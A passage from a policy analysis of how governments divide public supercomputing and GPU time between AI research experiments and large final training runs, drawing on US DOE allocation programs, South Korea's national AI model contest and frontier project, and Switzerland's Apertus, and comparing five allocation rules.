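These shares can change. The ALCC program's 2026–27 call, published in insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025), offers 10 to 30 percent of each machine. Slides from the DOE Office of Science (2009) gave a range of 5 to 30 percent and left the exact figure to one official, who would consult the centers' directors.

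Several rules favor large jobs. INCITE is meant for projects that would be impossible or unproductive without capability computing or other special features of these machines. The queue for Frontier, Oak Ridge's biggest machine, sorts jobs by number of nodes (servers) and moves the largest up faster. In 2024, jobs that each used at least a fifth of Frontier's nodes took 54 percent of its computing time (ORNL 2024).

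A project that runs large jobs may still receive a small share of a machine's total time. INCITE expected most of its 2026 awards on Frontier to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, though some could be higher. Frontier has about 9,400 nodes, so 2 million node-hours would occupy the whole machine for about nine days. A 100-day run on every node would need about 22.6 million, 11 times the top of that range. On Summit, an earlier machine, 39 INCITE projects used 22.5 million node-hours in 2020, according to the Oak Ridge computing center (OLCF, 2021). That is an average of 576,000 each, or about five days of the entire machine.

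Smaller work gets time in other ways. Jobs below the one-fifth mark still took 46 percent of Frontier's time. The Argonne computing center describes discretionary awards as rapid, small allocations for preparing projects and meeting immediate needs (ALCF 2023). The department's separate center in California reserved 60 to 85 percent of its time in 2009 for research under the department's own science programs.

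These arrangements would suit AI experiments less well than they suit physics simulations. INCITE takes proposals from mid-April to late June, announces awards at the end of October and gives access in January. An AI researcher who had an idea in July, just after the deadline, would wait 18 months to test it. The discretionary program is faster, but it has only a tenth of the computing time.

### South Korea's move from many teams to one project

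South Korea has gone further than the United States in using public chips to build a national model. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams for a contest to develop homegrown language models. The ministry planned to give the teams chips, data and money for staff, and to eliminate one team every six months, but the contest did not follow that plan exactly.

| Period | Teams | Chips per team | Result |
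|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to January 2026 | 5 | 512 B200s or 1,024 H100s for three of the teams | Naver Cloud and NC AI eliminated |
| First half of 2026 | 4, after Motif joined in February | 768 B200s | Motif eliminated in August |
| Second half of 2026 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage | About 1,000 B200s | Two finalists still to be chosen |
| 2027, as planned | 2 | 1,000 GPUs | Finalists may join a new project |

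The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports the first allotment. Two teams got no chips in that round because they were supplying them to the project. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports the elimination of Naver Cloud and NC AI, after which the ministry recruited a replacement. The Asia Business Daily's *Government: Upstage, SKT, and LG Advance in Second Dokpamo Evaluation* (2026) reports the later allotments.

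The ministry committed about as many chips in the third stage (3 teams × 1,000 = 3,000) as in the second (4 teams × 768 = 3,072), so eliminating one team gave each remaining team about 30 percent more. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) puts the cost of the third-stage allocation at 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months.

That is little compute for a team that has to run experiments and produce a model. A B200 peaks at about 2.2 × 10^15 operations per second, so a thousand of them at 25 percent utilization could perform roughly 9 × 10^24 FLOP in six months. A team that used half of this for experiments would have a little over 4 × 10^24 FLOP left for its final run, less than half of the lowest estimate for GPT-4o. Because teams are next evaluated on a finished model, they have little reason to start experiments that will help only a later model. Teams may have their own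 chips, which would ease the tradeoff.

Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the ministry was considering supporting a single entity instead of distributing GPUs among several companies, because the best foreign models were so far ahead. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks, Motif had the highest Korean score, 47, while the leading American models scored 61 to 63.

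In October the ministry announced a separate frontier AI project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won. About 3.9 trillion would provide 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs, which are newer and faster than the B200, and the other 800 billion would buy training data. Companies would have to match the money. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said officials had asked companies and experts whether more GPUs under the old system would close the gap. In an interview with 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, he described a shared view that Korea had to concentrate its resources. The companies had an interest in the answer, since any of them might win a place in the new project.

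The ministry first considered giving the project to the contest's two finalists. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told lawmakers that raising a company's support from about 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000 could look like favoritism, so the ministry chose an open call instead (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐*). Parliament passed the budget on December 2, 2026. Ryu had said the call would follow the budget, so the project had money before it had an operator or a published plan for dividing its chips.

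Chips concentrated in one organization can still be divided among several runs, as in the five-lab example. Korea's decision shows that a government under competitive pressure will concentrate its support, but not yet that it will sacrifice experiments.

### National models on shared machines

Switzerland trained a national model on Alps, a public supercomputer that also serves other sciences. Two technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing center released the model, Apertus, in September 2025. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 25 percent utilization, that is 7 million GPU-hours, or about a month on the machine's roughly 10,000 main chips. The final run therefore needed about 8 percent of a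 year's capacity, not counting the experiments behind it. As with BLOOM on France's Jean Zay, sharing the machine with other users limited how much of it one model could use.

The US Genesis Mission could put more pressure on shared machines. The executive order that created it calls for a platform combining the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing. It lists large-scale model training, simulation and inference among the platform's uses, but does not divide compute among them. The Department of Energy would have considerable freedom to use its existing machines for a large run. Its ALCC program can use up to 30 percent of a machine's time each year, which equals about 110 days on the whole machine. A 100-day run on all of Frontier could in principle fit within that share, but it would displace almost everything else the program supports there. The order does not require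 such a run, and the mission's aim of speeding up science could just as well lead to many smaller projects.

### What managers gain from a large run

A final run produces a model that a minister can present to the public and compare with foreign ones. After most experiments, researchers drop the idea they were testing. What they learn is useful, but the spending is hard to defend in a budget hearing, especially if the experiment used several million dollars' worth of chip time.

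South Korean officials have described the pressure to justify public spending on AI. Ryu said the ministry was looking for a target that people would agree had been worth the investment, because the frontier project would use so much public money. Bae warned lawmakers that failure could seriously affect the economy. Neither was talking about experiments, but officials who must justify a large sum have good reason to favor work with a visible result and a delivery date.

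Some Korean researchers and executives expect the pressure to distort spending. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* (김, 2026) reports that Kim Kee-eung, who directs a national AI research center, worries that the larger budget will still leave too little for developing original technology. Ko Byoung-chul, a professor of computer engineering, wants the government to publish its rules for allocating GPUs early and set some aside for small companies and university laboratories. Both speak for people who would benefit, but their concerns may still be valid.

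Performance measures can have a similar effect. Oak Ridge presents the share of Frontier's time used by large jobs alongside its count of scientific publications. A center that treats this share as an achievement has a reason to raise it, whether or not the large jobs produce better science.

A manager's expected time in office can also affect how much a program experiments. In the allocation model, a program that plans to train only one AI model could have no reason to run new experiments if it inherits enough knowledge. A manager who expects to leave after the first AI model has the same incentives, even if the government intends to continue the program for decades.

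Other incentives favor experiments. A failed giant run would be as visible as a successful one, so a cautious manager should want test runs first to reduce the risk. Outside reviewers can also defend work that has no immediate result. INCITE's reviewers judge a project's scientific merit, methods, team and requested resources, and the program reserves 10 percent of its allocatable time for early-career researchers.

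Competition among laboratories may be a stronger protection, because a researcher who can't get chips at one company can take an idea to another. Excluded competitors also have a reason to scrutinize official decisions. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif asked the ministry to disclose detailed scores and criteria after losing its place in the Korean contest. A consolidated program would remove much of this protection, because researchers would have no domestic rival to join and, if the program were secret, few outsiders could object. The program would need formal rules to do some of what competition does now.

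### Five rules for dividing the chips

Governments already use versions of three of the rules below, though mostly to divide chips among projects or teams. The other two are original suggestions.

| Rule | Nearest precedent | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed experiment reserve | US discretionary time; Ko's proposal | A strict definition of experiments | Managers relabel other work |
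| Review of proposals | INCITE and ALCC | Independent experts | Decisions come too slowly |
| Staged scale-up | The Korean contest; INCITE's readiness checks | Tests agreed in advance and power to stop | Teams aim for the test, or leaders ignore it |
| Alternating periods | None; original suggestion | A dependable training schedule | Training overruns into research time |
| Internal market in credits | None; original suggestion | A fair starting distribution and prices | Teams undervalue discoveries that help others |

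A reserve gives researchers chips that the final-run team can't take. Oak Ridge did something similar in 2020, when it provided 1.9 million node-hours on Summit to teams preparing software for Frontier, the next machine. Those teams did not have to compete for time with science projects that were ready to run. For an AI program that expects to train several models, the earlier calculations suggest reserving a third to a half of R&D compute. The reserve could be smaller for a short program that starts with a lot of inherited knowledge.

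The definition of the reserve matters as much as its percentage. If it covers everything outside the final run, managers can fill it with synthetic data generation and rejected versions of the flagship model while cutting ablations. If it is measured in GPU-hours, they can fill it with slow or poorly connected chips. A 30 percent reserve whose chips do half as much work per hour as the rest provides only about 18 percent of the program's useful operations. The rule should therefore set a minimum for testing new methods and guarantee part of it on machines that can handle large trials. The reserve doesn't have to be a fixed set of chips, because a scheduler can adjust priorities so that each group receives its share over a month or a year.

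Reserved time may also go unused. ALCF's *Pullback Policy* lets Argonne take back up to 15 percent of the unused balance from an INCITE project that has used less than 15 percent of its time by May 1. South Korea has a similar rule for a separate set of about 3,000 GPUs, which it divided among 52 of 121 proposed government projects, Digital Today reports. Officials check use every month and reassign idle chips. In a pooled program, reclaimed time should go to other experiments. If it went to the final run, managers could enlarge that run by delaying approval of experiments.

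Proposal review helps decide which experiments should get computing time from the reserve. INCITE assigns each proposal a primary reviewer and two secondary ones, and reviewers with a conflict of interest must step aside. Only the top quarter to third of new proposals receive time, and INCITE may give projects less than they requested so that it can support more of them. A consolidated program would struggle to find independent reviewers, because most of the country's leading experts might work for it. It could use academics with security clearance, or have researchers from one former company review proposals from another.

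Reviewing every experiment would be impractical. Kyutai did thousands of runs to develop Moshi, and needing approval for each one from a committee that met once a year would have stopped the project. But a small minority of those runs used most of the compute, so a program could control most of its compute use by reviewing only runs above a threshold, such as 1,000 GPU-hours, and letting researchers do smaller ones without waiting for approval.

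Reviewers should also allow researchers to change direction. INCITE has declined to renew some projects because they changed scope or made too little progress toward their original goals. That is reasonable for a simulation with a known purpose, but an AI experiment may be most useful when its result gives researchers a reason to abandon the plan.

Staged scale-up applies the same scrutiny to the final run. INCITE's technical reviewers look for evidence that a project can use the machine efficiently, and may recommend a small preliminary award for a project that isn't ready. An AI program could likewise require a successful derisking run before each large increase in compute. The earlier worked forecast put the loss at 2.01 for a run of 10^24 FLOP. If a trial of that size reached only 2.05, it would only match the forecast for a run with about 2.6 times less compute. The program's leaders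 could agree beforehand to return the recipe to the researchers after a miss of this size.

The Korean contest shows how such decisions can go wrong. Motif led on the public benchmark index but lost on the total score, which also included scores from experts, users and a second set of benchmarks. The results were close, with first and fourth place differing by 4 points out of 40 on benchmarks, 2.4 out of 35 from experts and 5 out of 25 from users. Money Today attributed the result mainly to the user scores, but Ryu said no single category had decided it. Teams were also accused of tuning their models to the benchmarks, although the company that runs the index found no evidence of systematic memorization. The Korea Times (2025) reported that problems with the GPUs had delayed the first evaluation to January 2026.

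Spreading chips across several teams also takes time that a program in a hurry may not have. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026) cites critics who argued that the contest was too slow to choose a winner and scattered resources in its early stages. A consolidated program would avoid that problem by testing one recipe at increasing sizes, but it would lose the comparison with rival teams. The program's leaders might find it very hard to stop the run after announcing a flagship model, so someone who does not manage the run should have the power to halt it.

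Alternating periods would give the whole pool to experiments for part of the year and to training for the rest. If the training run took 100 days, researchers would have the pool for the other 265. They could use the best-connected machines for large trials, and the training team would get a recipe that included the latest results. An outside inspector could check compliance easily, needing to know only what the main cluster is doing on a given date.

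This arrangement depends on training finishing on time. If the run took 150 days because of a failure like the one at Arcee, researchers would lose 50 days, or 19 percent of their period. They would also have to stop at a fixed date even if an important trial were nearly complete. Reserving some older chips year-round for small experiments and AI agents would reduce both problems.

An internal market would give teams credits to spend on chip time and let them trade. Prices would vary by machine. If an hour cost two credits on the main cluster and one on an older cluster, a team with 1,000 credits could buy 500 hours on the main cluster or 1,000 on the older one. Researchers with small experiments would have a reason to leave the well-connected chips to those who need them, and no committee would have to assess every job. The compute credits pledged to the Genesis Mission are contributions,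 not an internal market.

Prices would reflect only what a result is worth to the team paying for it. Suppose an experiment costs 100 credits and would save 30 credits for each of five teams. It is worth 150 credits to the program, but no team would pay for it alone. The program could subsidize experiments whose results everyone shares, but someone would have to judge which ones deserve a subsidy. The program's leaders would also still make the main decision, because the size of the final run would depend on how many credits they gave the team responsible for it at the start.
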